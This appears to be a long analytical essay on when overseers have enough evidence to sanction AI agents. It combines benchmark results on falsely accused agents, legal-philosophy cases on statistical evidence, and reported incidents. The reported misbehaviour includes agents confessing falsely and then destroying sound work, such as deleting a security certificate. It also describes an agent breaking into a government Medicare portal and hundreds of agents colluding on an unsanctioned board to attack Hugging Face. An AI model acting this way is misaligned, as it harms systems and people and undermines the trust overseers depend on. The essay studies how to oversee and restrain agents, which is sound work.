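| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.2% | 7.5% | 35.2% | 5.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 60.1% | 6.8% | 45.3% | 7.9% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 60.0% | 1.1% | 56.9% | 2.0% |
| All 14 models | 36.6% | 7.2% | 24.8% | 4.6% |

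When falsely accused, weaker models mostly confessed and then broke something. The strongest models did damage less often, but in more than half of the runs where they did, they had already found and cited the evidence that the work was sound. GPT-5.6 Sol also did this when an infrastructure lead blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. It recognised that it had no replacement certificate and that removing the existing one would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway.

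Accusations caused much more harm when someone in authority backed them. On a scale of 0 to 100, average harm was 35.8 in that case and 10.7 when the concern appeared as an ordinary loose end. An overseer's messages usually carry authority. Agents damaged about as much of the work they had finished in the same session (38.5 percent) as of the work they had inherited (34.6 percent). The software around the model also affected the result. Grok 4.5's damage rate rose from 27 percent in Claude Code to 43 percent in OpenCode, another coding tool.

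Mao and colleagues tried three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, pooling the results over four such tools. Without a safeguard, 41.9 percent of runs did damage. A written rule requiring the agent to show new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work cut this to 13.2 percent. A gate that blocked destructive commands until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed again cut it to 11.9 percent. The most effective safeguard used this gate only when the recent transcript looked like a false confession or a failure to use the evidence. It cut the damage rate to 10.8 percent and average harm by about 74 percent. However, every accusation in the benchmark is false, so a gate that refused all reversals would get a perfect score. Nobody yet knows how often these gates would delay a repair that was needed.

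CAVE-Bench tests accusations of faulty work against an agent that still has its tools, not sanctions for misconduct. A suspended agent cannot delete a certificate, so the 60 percent figure does not measure the chance that a wrongful suspension causes damage. The figure should be included in *a* only when the overseer tells an innocent agent that it has done wrong and lets it keep working. Even then, the overseer can avoid most of the harm by withdrawing the agent's permission to make changes before accusing it.

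The damage is harder to undo in some tasks than in others. A backup can restore a deleted report, but in one CAVE-Bench task the accusation could lead the agent to redirect a €12,000 payment to an unverified account, and that money may not be recoverable. A false accusation in a shared project file can also mislead every copy of the agent that reads it. Across the benchmark, agents accepted accusations planted in project files and acted on them destructively in 39.7 percent of runs.

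### Can the agent itself be wronged?

An innocent agent can lose something in a morally important sense only if it is a moral patient, meaning that harm to it matters for its own sake. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes moral patients, which have rights, from moral agents, which have responsibilities. A simple animal that feels pain is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Software engineers use "agent" in a weaker sense that implies neither rights nor responsibilities.

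Long, Sebo and colleagues argued in 2024 that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will soon be conscious or robustly agentic, and that either property could make them moral patients. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go further in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), arguing that language models equipped to observe, remember and plan already have wellbeing, whether or not they are conscious. They don't claim to have proved this, but they think the uncertainty alone should change how people treat such systems.

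*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) argues that an AI system could be a person without feeling anything. It uses the political philosopher John Rawls's account, on which a person is anyone with the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. Such a system would have valid claims of its own, so a false verdict could presumably be an injustice to it even if it did not suffer. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that no current system has these capacities and that none will acquire them unless developers deliberately build them in. They add that the capacities must persist over time, so an instance that runs for a few minutes might be sentient but is much less clearly a person.

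According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a proposed framework for assessing AI consciousness, the neuroscientist Anil Seth accepts that overlooking real consciousness would be a grave error, but he is more worried about the dangers of seeing it where there is none. People might waste resources on AI "welfare", companies could exploit users' attachment, and regulators might find it harder to control AI systems for safety. This last danger applies directly to an overseer, who might spare a dangerous agent out of concern for feelings it does not have.

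*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that penalties can work on an agent as long as it behaves as if it were pursuing goals, even without the fear and pain through which they work on people. If that is right, the fact that an agent avoids sanctions is no evidence that they hurt it.

The overseer doesn't have to settle this dispute to take account of it. Let *m* be its credence that the agent is a moral patient, *W* the harm to the agent of a wrongful sanction if it is one, and *a*₀ all the other costs. Then

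$$a = a_0 + mW, \qquad \text{threshold} = \frac{a_0 + mW}{a_0 + mW + b}$$

For removal, with *a*₀ = 60 and *b* = 100, the threshold is 37.5 percent if the agent's own loss counts for nothing. With *m* at 1 percent and *W* at 100, the threshold rises only to 37.9 percent. If *W* is 10,000, because removal would be something like a death, the same 1 percent credence raises the threshold to 61.5 percent. A small credence therefore does not by itself justify ignoring the agent's interests, but a sceptic can fairly reply that nobody knows how to estimate *W*.

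The formula also assumes that the harm counts only if the agent is innocent. Someone who thinks a guilty agent's suffering is just as bad must also subtract *mW* from *b*, which makes the threshold (*a*₀ + *mW*)/(*a*₀ + *b*). When *W* is 10,000, the threshold is 100 percent, so no evidence would justify removal.

The number of copies also matters. *From cacophony to hierarchy* notes that it is unclear which entity associated with a language model would be the moral patient. If each instance is one, deleting a thousand of them multiplies *mW* by a thousand, but if the patient is the model, stopping a single instance may not harm the model at all.

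Existing proposals fit the formula fairly well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites the philosopher Jonathan Birch's view that precautions should be proportionate to the probability of sentience, and gives Anthropic's decision to let some models end persistently abusive conversations as an example of a precaution with few drawbacks. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes trials for AI systems that count as persons, with a higher burden of proof because the punishment might be permanent destruction, disabling or alteration. A high *W* likewise raises the threshold in the formula.

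### The cost of sparing a guilty agent

The threshold also depends on *b*, the cost of sparing a guilty agent. An incident in Australia shows what this cost can include. On 19 June 2026, local time, an internal OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government portal for health spending figures. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. The agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password.

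The agent retrieved public and non-public files, as *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also reported. The agent read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted any data.

If that is right, the direct damage was small, and much of the harm came from the delay. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, where staff noticed the message the next day. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the gap between breach and notification at 84 days. Services Australia did not confirm the vulnerability until 15 September, so anyone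 else who found it before then could have used it. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

A block in June could have prevented nearly all of this harm, whereas sanctioning the agent in August would have undone almost none of it. Much of the harm that leads people to call for punishment is therefore a reason to restrain an agent quickly, and the *b* of a later sanction includes only the harm that the sanction can still prevent. One incident can't establish a typical value for *b*, since the same intrusion could have done far more harm on a server that held patient records. The size of OpenAI's review also shows why *a* matters. In a billion runs, a monitor that wrongly flagged one in a million would raise about a thousand false alarms.

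### Two sanctions under low and high estimates

This example compares suspending an agent for a week while keeping its weights and memory with permanently deleting a custom-trained model that has no backup. The losses below are invented. As in the earlier comparison of doing nothing, pausing and removing, a guilty agent causes a loss of 100 if the overseer leaves it alone, 10 if suspended and 0 if deleted. The agent's own loss counts only if it is innocent. The high estimates use a 1 percent credence that the agent has moral status, with *W* at 100 for suspension and 10,000 for deletion.

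| Cost if the agent is innocent | Suspension, low | Suspension, high | Deletion, low | Deletion, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' stopped tasks | 1 | 8 | 5 | 30 |
| Operator's lost service | 1 | 10 | 20 | 120 |
| Overseer's credibility | 1 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| People who rely on the work | 0 | 12 | 1 | 30 |
| The agent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 3 | 36 | 30 | 300 |
| **Threshold compared with doing nothing** | 3% | 29% | 23% | 75% |
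| **Threshold compared with suspension** | – | – | 73% | 96% |

An overseer who can delete an agent can usually suspend it instead, and suspension prevents 90 of the 100 units of harm. Deletion prevents 10 more, but if the agent is innocent, deletion does more harm than suspension to the agent and everyone around it, by 27 units on the low estimates and 264 on the high ones. Deletion is therefore better than suspension only if the probability that the agent misbehaved is above 27/37, or 73 percent, on the low estimates and 264/274, or 96 percent, on the high ones. If the only alternative to deletion were to do nothing, the threshold on the low estimates would be 23 percent.

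At a 48 percent probability of misbehaviour, the overseer should suspend the agent rather than delete it under both sets of estimates. The dispute over AI welfare makes little difference to this choice, because setting the agent's own loss to zero in the high estimates lowers the threshold for deleting rather than suspending only from 96 to 94 percent.

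## Can anyone be blamed on probability alone?

Under the thresholds derived so far, evidence affects a decision only by changing the probability of guilt. Many philosophers and legal scholars reject this when the decision is whether to blame someone or find them guilty. They think some evidence can make guilt extremely probable without entitling anyone to condemn the accused. Most of the debate is about a few invented cases.

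### The cases

The legal scholar Charles Nesson devised the Prisoners case in 1979. Twenty-five men are exercising in a prison yard when twenty-four of them kill a guard and the other takes no part. A distant witness sees this but can't tell the men apart, and there is no other evidence. The state puts one of the twenty-five on trial. The probability that he is guilty is 24/25, or 0.96, which is above the 0.9 or 0.95 that legal probabilists suggest for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Most people who discuss the case still think the jury should acquit him.

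In *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, the philosopher Lara Buchak compares a standard case from legal scholarship, the Blue Bus, with one of her own, the Green Bus. In the Blue Bus case, a blue bus hits a woman's car at night. The Blue Bus Company runs 80 percent of the city's blue buses, and the Red Bus Company runs the rest. In the Green Bus case, the bus is green, and two companies each run half of the green buses. An eyewitness who is wrong a quarter of the time says the bus belonged to the Green Bus Company.

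Buchak also describes someone who leaves a seminar room and returns to find their phone gone. Only Jake and Barbara were there. If men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, and there is no other evidence, the probability that Jake took it is 10/11, or about 0.91. In another version, men and women steal equally often, but a witness who is right 90 percent of the time says she saw Jake take the phone.

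*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes two lottery cases in which there is nobody to blame. The first player had a one-in-a-million chance of winning and hasn't heard the result of the draw, which has already taken place. The second player had a one-in-a-thousand chance, checks the winning numbers in the newspaper and doesn't find the ticket there. Newspapers make mistakes, and the example assumes they make just enough of them that the second player's chance of having won is also one in a million.

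| Case | Evidence | Probability | Common judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners | 24 of the 25 men did it | 0.96 | Acquit |
| Blue Bus | Market share | 0.80 | Company not liable |
| Green Bus | Eyewitness | 0.75 | Company liable |
| Stolen phone | Men steal more often | 0.91 | Do not blame Jake |
| Stolen phone | Eyewitness | 0.90 | Blame Jake |
| Lottery | The odds | 0.999999 | Player doesn't know that the ticket lost |
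| Lottery | The odds and a newspaper | 0.999999 | Player knows that the ticket lost |

The merely statistical evidence makes each claim at least as probable as the witness or the newspaper does, yet people trust it less, and courts seem to as well. Buchak cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's view that the overwhelming majority of courts would reject the claim against the Blue Bus Company, although a civil plaintiff is supposed to need only a probability above 0.5. Buchak's own guess is that a court would rule against the Green Bus Company.

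### From belief to blame

Buchak is mainly interested in what people should believe. Someone who believes that Jake took the phone has ruled out that he didn't, and is mistaken if Barbara turns out to have it. Someone with a credence of 0.91 that Jake took it has not made that mistake, because their credence allowed for the possibility that Barbara did. Buchak thinks the phone's owner should believe Jake took it if the witness says so, but not because men steal more often, since Jake could fairly protest that the owner would then know nothing about him in particular.

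If she is right, the owner should believe the less probable accusation rather than the more probable one, so no threshold of credence determines when to believe. Raising the threshold when more is at stake doesn't help, because the phone and the accusation are the same in both versions. Nor does it help to say that 0.75 is too low for belief in the Green Bus case, because the puzzle remains if, as Buchak suggests, the Blue Bus Company's share is raised to 95 percent and the witness's reliability to 90 percent.

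A threshold rule can even imply the opposite of the common judgement. If blaming Jake falsely is 9.5 times as bad as wrongly letting him off, the threshold is 9.5/10.5, or about 0.905. Under this rule, the owner should blame Jake when the evidence is that he is a man, but not when a witness reports seeing him take the phone.

The difference might lie elsewhere in the owner's credences. Perhaps a credence based on statistics gives way more easily when new evidence arrives. Buchak checks this by adding an independent witness to each bus case, right 75 percent of the time, who says that the bus belonged to the other company. The credence that the Blue Bus Company was responsible falls from 0.8 to

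$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.8}{0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.2} \approx 0.57$$

The credence that the Green Bus Company was responsible falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The credence based on statistics is, if anything, slightly harder to change.

Buchak suspects that belief depends on causes. If Jake took the phone, the theft caused the witness to report it, but it did not cause him to be a man. Two people can have the same credence that someone is guilty even though the deed caused only one person's evidence, because probabilities alone don't generally distinguish causation from correlation.

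Buchak also thinks that a belief can disappear as its probability rises. In her example, a game-show contestant believes that she won't win, with a credence of 0.95, because a rival who hates her is choosing the winner. The contestant then learns that the winner will instead be chosen by a fair lottery with 100 tickets. Her credence that she won't win rises to 0.99, but Buchak thinks she should now believe only that she will almost certainly lose.

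This matters for blame only if blame depends on belief rather than credence. Under the norm Buchak proposes, people should blame someone when they believe or know that this person did wrong, and otherwise not at all. The amount of blame depends on how serious the wrong was. She compares a 0.99 credence that someone stole a candy bar with a 0.2 credence that someone stole from a hungry orphan. People resent the first suspect a little and the second not at all. If blame were credence multiplied by seriousness, and the second theft were ten times as bad, the second suspect would get about twice as much blame as the first (2 versus 0.99).

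People sometimes seem to blame by degrees, for instance when a colleague misses a meeting but may have had a good excuse. Buchak suggests comparing people's attitude towards this colleague with their attitude towards one who came late and certainly had no excuse. If the expected wrong is equal in both cases but the attitudes differ, people aren't just scaling their blame by their credence. However, Buchak reports no experiment and leaves readers to run this test by introspection.

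The orphan example doesn't refute a threshold rule, because such a rule also gives an all-or-nothing answer. Buchak accepts that a threshold rule would explain why people want stronger evidence for more serious charges. But she objects that it can't distinguish the two versions of the phone case, since a mistake would be equally bad in both.

A defender of a probability threshold for blame could answer that blaming someone on statistics alone is bad in itself, perhaps because it burdens innocent people who, through no fault of their own, belong to a group in which wrongdoing is common. This would raise the threshold for statistical evidence, but a high enough probability could still meet it. Buchak thinks that such blame is forbidden even if 99.9 percent of the group steals.

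That claim rests only on intuition. Anyone who doesn't share the intuition can keep the threshold rule and add a heavy penalty for blaming someone on statistics alone. Buchak admits that this might require only a modest revision of ordinary judgements, though she thinks it hides the real reason people withhold blame. Another response is that blame requires certainty. Then the statistic couldn't justify blaming Jake, but neither could the witness's testimony or almost any other eyewitness account.

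Buchak objects to relying on statistics in some decisions about people but not in others. She thinks a doctor choosing between two drugs should consider that a condition is common in the patient's ethnic group, if the test for it is painful and expensive. But she thinks a policeman shouldn't use the fact that more drivers in a particular group are impaired as a reason to stop them more often, even if doing so would make the road safer. The stop, unlike the prescription, implies a judgement about the driver's character. She is torn about a shopkeeper who watches a teenager more closely because many teenagers shoplift, since this is both a reasonable precaution and close to an accusation. On this view, a protective purpose isn't enough to turn blame into a mere precaution.

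### What statistics might lack

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed a causal explanation in 1986. In the Green Bus case, the bus that hit the car caused the eyewitness to see what she reported. The Blue Bus Company's market share would have been the same whichever bus hit the car. If a court found against the company based on its market share, it would be right only by luck.

It is hard to say which causal connections count. In *Statistical Resentment*, Enoch and Spectre describe causal accounts as requiring that the deed helped to cause the evidence. That would exclude a threat the accused made a week before the crime, although the threat is plainly evidence about him in particular. A looser requirement would admit the threat, since the same hatred may have caused both the threat and the crime. But its defenders would then have to explain why belonging to a violent group isn't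 also causally connected to violence.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher instead use *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not hold it if it were false. The player who knows only the odds would believe the ticket had lost even if it had won, so that belief is insensitive. The player with the newspaper would probably have seen that the ticket had won and changed their mind.

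The same test separates the other cases. If the other company's bus had hit the car, the Green Bus witness would probably have said so, but the Blue Bus Company's market share would not have changed. If the man on trial in Prisoners had been the one who took no part, twenty-four of the twenty-five prisoners would still have attacked.

Sensitivity can also explain why DNA evidence often seems acceptable, even though its strength is usually stated as a probability. If the suspect hadn't left the sample at the crime scene, it would probably not have matched him. Enoch and Spectre contrast this with an imagined gene whose carriers badmouth their friends 99 percent of the time. Resenting a carrier for having the gene still seems wrong, and sensitivity explains why, since the test would have found the gene whether or not this carrier had badmouthed a friend.

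Enoch and colleagues defend the legal rule by its effect on people's incentives. They don't think sensitivity justifies the rule, and they ask why a court should care whether its finding has a quality that philosophers admire. They also don't insist that all knowledge requires sensitivity, a claim that has drawn counterexamples for decades.

The law is meant to give people a reason to behave well. If the court in Prisoners convicts on the figure of 24 out of 25, it will convict the man who stood aside as readily as the men who killed the guard. Standing aside would give a prisoner no protection from punishment. A witness who can tell the men apart does give him that protection, because her evidence depends on what he does. So the test that explains why the statistic doesn't provide knowledge also explains why convicting on it would weaken the incentive to obey the law. Enoch and Fisher develop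 both ideas for legal scholars in *Sense and "Sensitivity"*.

An argument from incentives works best for courts, which announce rules that people can plan around. Enoch and Spectre concede that it is much less clear whether the argument extends to one person silently resenting another.

Ross lists several other explanations of what statistics lack. One is that a belief based on statistics isn't *safe*, because it could too easily have been false. Another is that statistics leave open possibilities of error that the accuser needed to rule out. The philosopher Martin Smith appeals to *normic support*, which evidence gives a belief only if an error would need explaining. If the witness to the phone theft was wrong, something must explain her mistake, such as bad light or a lie. But if Barbara turns out to be the thief although men steal more often, there is nothing to explain. Ross observes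 that almost all of these accounts oppose verdicts based on statistics alone, in both civil and criminal cases, although some make an exception for evidence with a minute chance of error, such as DNA.

### Moss and the knowledge requirement

Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) and later papers that legal proof requires knowledge. On her account, a jury must know that the accused is guilty to convict them of a crime, but in a civil case it only needs to know that the defendant is probably liable. Moss thinks that an opinion about what is probable can itself be knowledge, and that a well-founded guess at the same probability may not be.

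On Moss's account, a person who knows something can rule out the relevant ways it might be false. Moss adds a moral norm, the *rule of consideration*, under which people forming opinions about someone should often keep in mind that this person may be an exception to the statistics. That makes the possible exception relevant. Someone relying only on the statistics can't rule it out, but a witness can because she saw this particular person.

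One objection is that knowledge is too strict a standard, since juries are seldom certain. Moss replies that knowledge doesn't require certainty. People can know who won an election from reading a newspaper, even though newspapers are sometimes wrong. A juror can likewise ignore far-fetched possibilities, such as the accused having an unknown twin. A doubt that would prevent the juror from knowing is roughly what the law already calls a reasonable doubt.

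Knowledge also requires truth, so a jury that convicts an innocent man has broken Moss's rule, even if the witnesses lied so well that no jury could have caught them. Moss accepts that the deceived jury made a mistake, but says it doesn't deserve criticism because it has an excellent excuse.

Moss argues that jurors can try to follow the rule even though they have no infallible way to tell knowledge from a convincing falsehood. Similarly, a driver obeys the speed limit by watching a speedometer that may be wrong. Jurors ask themselves whether they know that the accused did it, and convict if they think they do.

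A probabilist can still object to this answer. In practice, a jury acts on what it thinks it knows, and people think they know many things that are false. How many innocent people the rule convicts depends on how often jurors wrongly think they know a defendant is guilty, which is an empirical question that defining knowledge doesn't settle.

Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, argues for rejecting Moss's account and shows that it depends crucially on her moral norm. This is easiest to see in civil cases. Without the norm, it is unclear why a court couldn't know from market share alone that the Blue Bus Company was probably responsible, which on Moss's account would be enough for the woman to win. The norm also fits companies poorly. One may owe it to Jake to remember that he might be unlike other men, but it is harder to see why a court would owe this to a bus company.

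Enoch and Spectre make a similar point. Someone buying a car can rely on the fuel economy of most cars of that kind without ruling out that this one is unusual. Moss needs to explain why the possibility of an exception matters when the statistics are about a person and not when they are about a car. Enoch and Spectre think that this explanation, if she has one, would by itself answer the original question of why statistics are worse evidence against people.

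### One explanation or several?

Enoch and Spectre look for a theory that explains all these judgements and conclude that there probably isn't one. Their central case is a workplace where nearly everyone speaks ill of their colleagues. They think it would be ridiculous to resent a particular colleague on that basis alone, but that a reliable friend's report could justify resentment even if it made the offence no more probable than the workplace pattern does. They then collect other cases that seem similar and check which theories can explain them.

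The problem with blaming someone on statistics alone can't only be that it wrongs them, because praising someone on statistics alone is just as odd. Suppose that most philosophers in a certain school have the courage to criticize the powerful. It would be silly to admire two particular members for their courage knowing only that they belong to the school, but it would hardly wrong them.

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain everything either. Most people believe that none of their close friends has the same four-digit PIN as they do, and they seem justified. If people choose PINs at random, someone with twenty friends has about a one-in-500 chance of being wrong. That is 2,000 times the chance of winning the one-in-a-million lottery, yet people are more willing to say they know their friends' PINs are different than to say they know a lottery ticket will lose.

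Enoch and Spectre think another case refutes knowledge accounts. Sometimes a person knows a colleague well enough to know that the colleague will badmouth them next week. Resenting the colleague today would be out of place, even though the evidence is about this individual and may amount to knowledge. But a defender of the knowledge requirement can reply that the colleague hasn't done anything yet. Buchak's norm, for instance, requires a transgression that has already happened. The case refutes the knowledge account only if resenting someone before they act is wrong for the same reason as resenting someone on statistical evidence. Enoch and Spectre are fairly sure that it is, but their only support is their sense that the cases are alike.

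They also reject the idea that high moral stakes explain why statistics are insufficient. If 20 of the 100 balls in an urn are red, your credence that a randomly drawn ball is red should be 0.2, however much depends on the outcome. Your credence should likewise match the proportion when a colleague is picked at random from a workplace where most people badmouth each other. Yet even thinking that this particular colleague has *probably* badmouthed you seems offensive in much the same way as resenting them. Raising the standard for belief or knowledge doesn't change this credence, so it doesn't remove the offence.

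They find more promise in three explanations that need no special moral theory. The first is that people usually know a lot about those they resent. Let *T* be the claim that the colleague badmouthed someone, *E*₁ everything known about this colleague, and *E*₂ the office statistic. If *E*₁ already contains whatever the statistic could reveal, then

$$P(T \mid E_1 \,\&\, E_2) = P(T \mid E_1)$$

and counting the statistic as well would be counting the same information twice. This explains why it seems wrong to resent a colleague in a malicious department more than one in a friendly department when the personal evidence is the same. It doesn't explain why statistical resentment of a stranger seems wrong, since there is no personal evidence to replace the statistic.

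A second explanation is that a 90 percent rate in the office gives a 90 percent probability for one colleague only if that colleague was, in effect, chosen at random. Often the accuser picked this colleague for a reason, and the reason may change the odds. A third is that someone who looks up statistics about their colleagues but doesn't ask the colleague they suspect has investigated badly. Enoch and Spectre answer both with a case meant to avoid these flaws, in which the accuser had to read a report on the department while on holiday and had no way to ask questions. Resenting a particular colleague because of the report still seems wrong to them.

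They therefore recommend accepting several partial explanations, perhaps with a different account for courts than for private resentment. They also say that resentment based on statistics alone may be acceptable in some cases, possibly including some with DNA evidence. They share Buchak's sense that something is wrong with the central case, but their position is much less strict than her absolute prohibition.

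### The case for statistical verdicts

If nobody can explain what is wrong with statistical verdicts, there may be nothing wrong with them. Enoch and colleagues take this possibility seriously and point out that eyewitness testimony is also partly statistical. A witness who is right 70 percent of the time will be wrong about 30 or so of every 100 buses she identifies as the Blue Bus Company's. A court that trusts her relies on her record in other cases, much as it would rely on the company's market share.

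Refusing to rely on statistics also produces more errors. In 1,000 accidents like the one in the Blue Bus case, a court that always finds against the company is wrong 200 times, while one that always dismisses the claim is wrong 800 times, each time leaving an injured woman without compensation. The court that dismisses these claims would presumably accept the Green Bus witness, whose testimony would be wrong in 250 cases out of 1,000.

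Prisoners is harder to accept, but the same reasoning applies. If the state tries all twenty-five men on the same evidence, convicting them all produces one wrongful conviction, and acquitting them all produces twenty-four wrongful acquittals. Even if a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, convicting them all does 10 units of harm and acquitting them all does 24. People recoil from this partly because they can be sure that one of the convicted men is innocent. But a court that convicts twenty-five unconnected defendants on testimony that is right 96 percent of the time should also expect to convict one innocent person, though it can't be certain that it has.

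Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, rejects the moral objections to blaming someone on probability alone, including the claims that courts should treat defendants as unique individuals, that relying on bare odds gambles with a person's liberty or property, and that a jury needs an actual belief in guilt. He concludes that these objections amount to a wish to make the risk of error less visible. Probabilists made much the same reply to Tribe.

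A defender of statistical verdicts can also grant that statistics never provide knowledge but deny that a court needs it. Enoch and Spectre defend the legal rule on other grounds, but they agree that courts don't need knowledge. They call it "knowledge-fetishism" to give up other goods, such as deterring crime, merely to give verdicts a favoured epistemic status, and *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* takes up the same complaint. Someone choosing between two court systems to live under would have good reason to prefer the one that convicted fewer innocent people, even if fewer of its correct verdicts counted as knowledge.

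The intuitions may be unreliable. Buchak acknowledges that people give too much weight to testimony and too little to base rates, which could explain part of the preference for the Green Bus witness. But that bias wouldn't explain the lottery cases, where the odds are easy to grasp and people still deny that the player knows.

Courts may also have a probabilistic reason to reject the claim against the Blue Bus Company. A real plaintiff who offers only market share may have looked for better evidence and found that it pointed to the other company. Enoch and Spectre attribute a similar suggestion to the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner. If he is right, the probability in a real case might be well below 0.8, and a court could dismiss the claim without abandoning the threshold rule. This explanation doesn't apply to Prisoners, where the story leaves no better evidence to find.

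The strongest reply to the error count is the argument from incentives, because it also appeals to consequences. If courts always found against the Blue Bus Company, it would pay for all 1,000 accidents, though it caused only 800. The Red Bus Company would pay for none of its 200, so it would save nothing in damages by driving more carefully, and there might soon be more than 1,000 accidents. The count of 200 errors against 800 leaves this out because it treats the number of accidents as fixed.

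In civil cases, a court can reduce the problem by dividing the damages. If the Blue Bus Company paid 80 percent of the loss each time and the Red Bus Company 20 percent, each would pay in total for as much harm as it had caused. But a company that became more careful than its rival would still pay according to the size of its fleet. The Supreme Court of California adopted a version of this in 1980, in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*. Women whose mothers had taken the drug DES in pregnancy couldn't show which company had made the pills that harmed them, and the court allowed them to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. Buchak considers similar schemes for criminal trials, with two years in prison at a credence of 0.9 and four at 0.95. She grants that such a system might maximise expected utility, but thinks courts reject it because a jury has to say whether the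 accused committed the crime.

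## When is an overseer's evidence good enough to blame an AI agent?

In the philosophers' cases, a court has one piece of evidence and no way to get more. An overseer usually has several pieces, drawn from four kinds of evidence. It may know how often the agent's model family misbehaves. It may have a score from a classifier, a program that rates how suspicious this run looks, or a log of the action itself. It may also have the agent's own account, either the reasoning it wrote as it worked or its reply to the accusation.

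### Four kinds of evidence

The table shows how each kind of evidence fares under three accounts of what statistical evidence lacks: Thomson's causal account, the sensitivity account of Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, and Moss's knowledge account.

| Evidence | Did the deed help to cause it? | Would it probably be missing if the agent were innocent? | Can the overseer know from it that this agent did it? |
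|---|---|---|---|
| Model family's misbehaviour rate | No | No | No |
| Classifier score | If the score picked up the deed | If the score picked up the deed | Disputed |
| Logged action | Yes, if nobody altered the log | Yes, if nobody altered the log | Yes, but not why |
| Agent's own account | Sometimes | Often not | Seldom, without support |

The misbehaviour rate is not good enough evidence for blame, for the same reason that the bus company's market share is not. If 30 percent of a model's runs break a rule, that figure is the same whether or not this particular run broke the rule.

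A log entry is much better evidence, because the command itself produces it. An overseer who reads in the log that the agent deleted a job can normally know that it did. The entry doesn't show whether the agent had permission or what it was trying to do, and it is weak evidence if the agent could write to the log.

Confessions can be weak evidence because an accusation alone can prompt them. In the CAVE-Bench experiment, where every accusation was false, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted blame and damaged sound work in 35.2 percent of runs. Even if it always confessed when guilty, a confession would be only about 2.8 times (1/0.352) as likely from a guilty agent as from an innocent one. At that ratio, a confession would raise an overseer's credence in guilt from 48 percent to about 72 percent. The 35.2 percent rate may not hold for other models or for accusations of misconduct.

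### Why a classifier score is the hard case

A classifier score is like testimony in that it depends on what the agent did in this run. But it is also like a market share, because the overseer needs information from other runs to interpret it. Without knowing how often runs with that score turned out to involve misbehavior, the overseer can't tell how much weight to give it.

Suppose the monitor from the running example flags a run in which the agent did misbehave. If the agent had behaved well, the monitor would probably not have flagged the run, so the flag passes the sensitivity test. But sensitivity can't be enough for blame, because an overseer who blamed every agent this monitor flagged would be wrong more than half the time.

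The monitor's false alarm rate of 1 percent is also an average. An agent whose job is to test a company's own defences issues commands that look like an attack even when it follows its instructions. If the monitor flags 40 percent of such well-behaved runs, the likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 90 to 2.25, and the probability of guilt falls from 48 percent to about 2 percent. The score then mostly reflects the agent's job, so it is close to merely statistical evidence, even though the classifier computed it from this run.

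An overseer can test how much a classifier's score depends on a suspect command by deleting the command from a copy of the transcript and running the classifier again. If the score falls from 0.95 to 0.10, the command was responsible for most of it. If the score falls only to 0.90, it mostly reflects other things about the agent and is very little evidence that the agent committed the suspected act.

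Even when a score passes this check, the overseer may still not know that the agent misbehaved. Courts judge witnesses by their record too, but a witness can also describe what she saw, which gives the court something to investigate. On Martin Smith's account, a witness's mistake would also need explaining, whereas a developer who expects one false flag in a hundred well-behaved runs doesn't need to explain one when it occurs. A monitor that identifies the suspicious command is closer to a witness, because a reviewer can look up the command in the log. An overseer who has only a score should use it to decide which logs to read.

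### The Hugging Face incident

A real counterpart of the Prisoners case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. If an investigator picks one of the 1,200 at random, the probability that it took part in the attack is about 58 percent.

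There was even a prisoner who stood aside. METR found one agent that judged the activity malicious and decided to avoid it.

The 58 percent figure is less reliable than the 24 out of 25 in Prisoners. Buchak considers it reasonable to match a credence to the frequency in a group if there is no narrower or competing group to use, but here there are several. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, only 3.5 percent of them took part in the attack. Among agents active on the board at the height of the attack, over 90 percent did. The share also differs by model. METR had transcripts from 1,074 board users that were copies of an unreleased internal model and 122 that were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it estimated that copies of Sol made up about 5 percent of the attackers. That implies a roughly 62 percent probability that a given copy of the internal model took part, and 29 percent for a copy of Sol.

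On the losses assumed in the three-act table, an overseer that hasn't yet read an agent's log should pause the agent at a probability of 58 percent, and also at 29 or even 3.5 percent. The knowledge requirement allows this too, so the overseer can stop all 1,200 agents, cut off their access to outside systems and preserve their transcripts. It can also say that each agent used the board, because a text search of the transcripts established this, but it can't yet say that a particular agent attacked Hugging Face. Enoch and Spectre raise the possibility that statistics can support an attitude towards whoever fits a description, but not towards a particular individual. If so, an investigator could condemn whichever agents joined the attack without condemning one picked at random.

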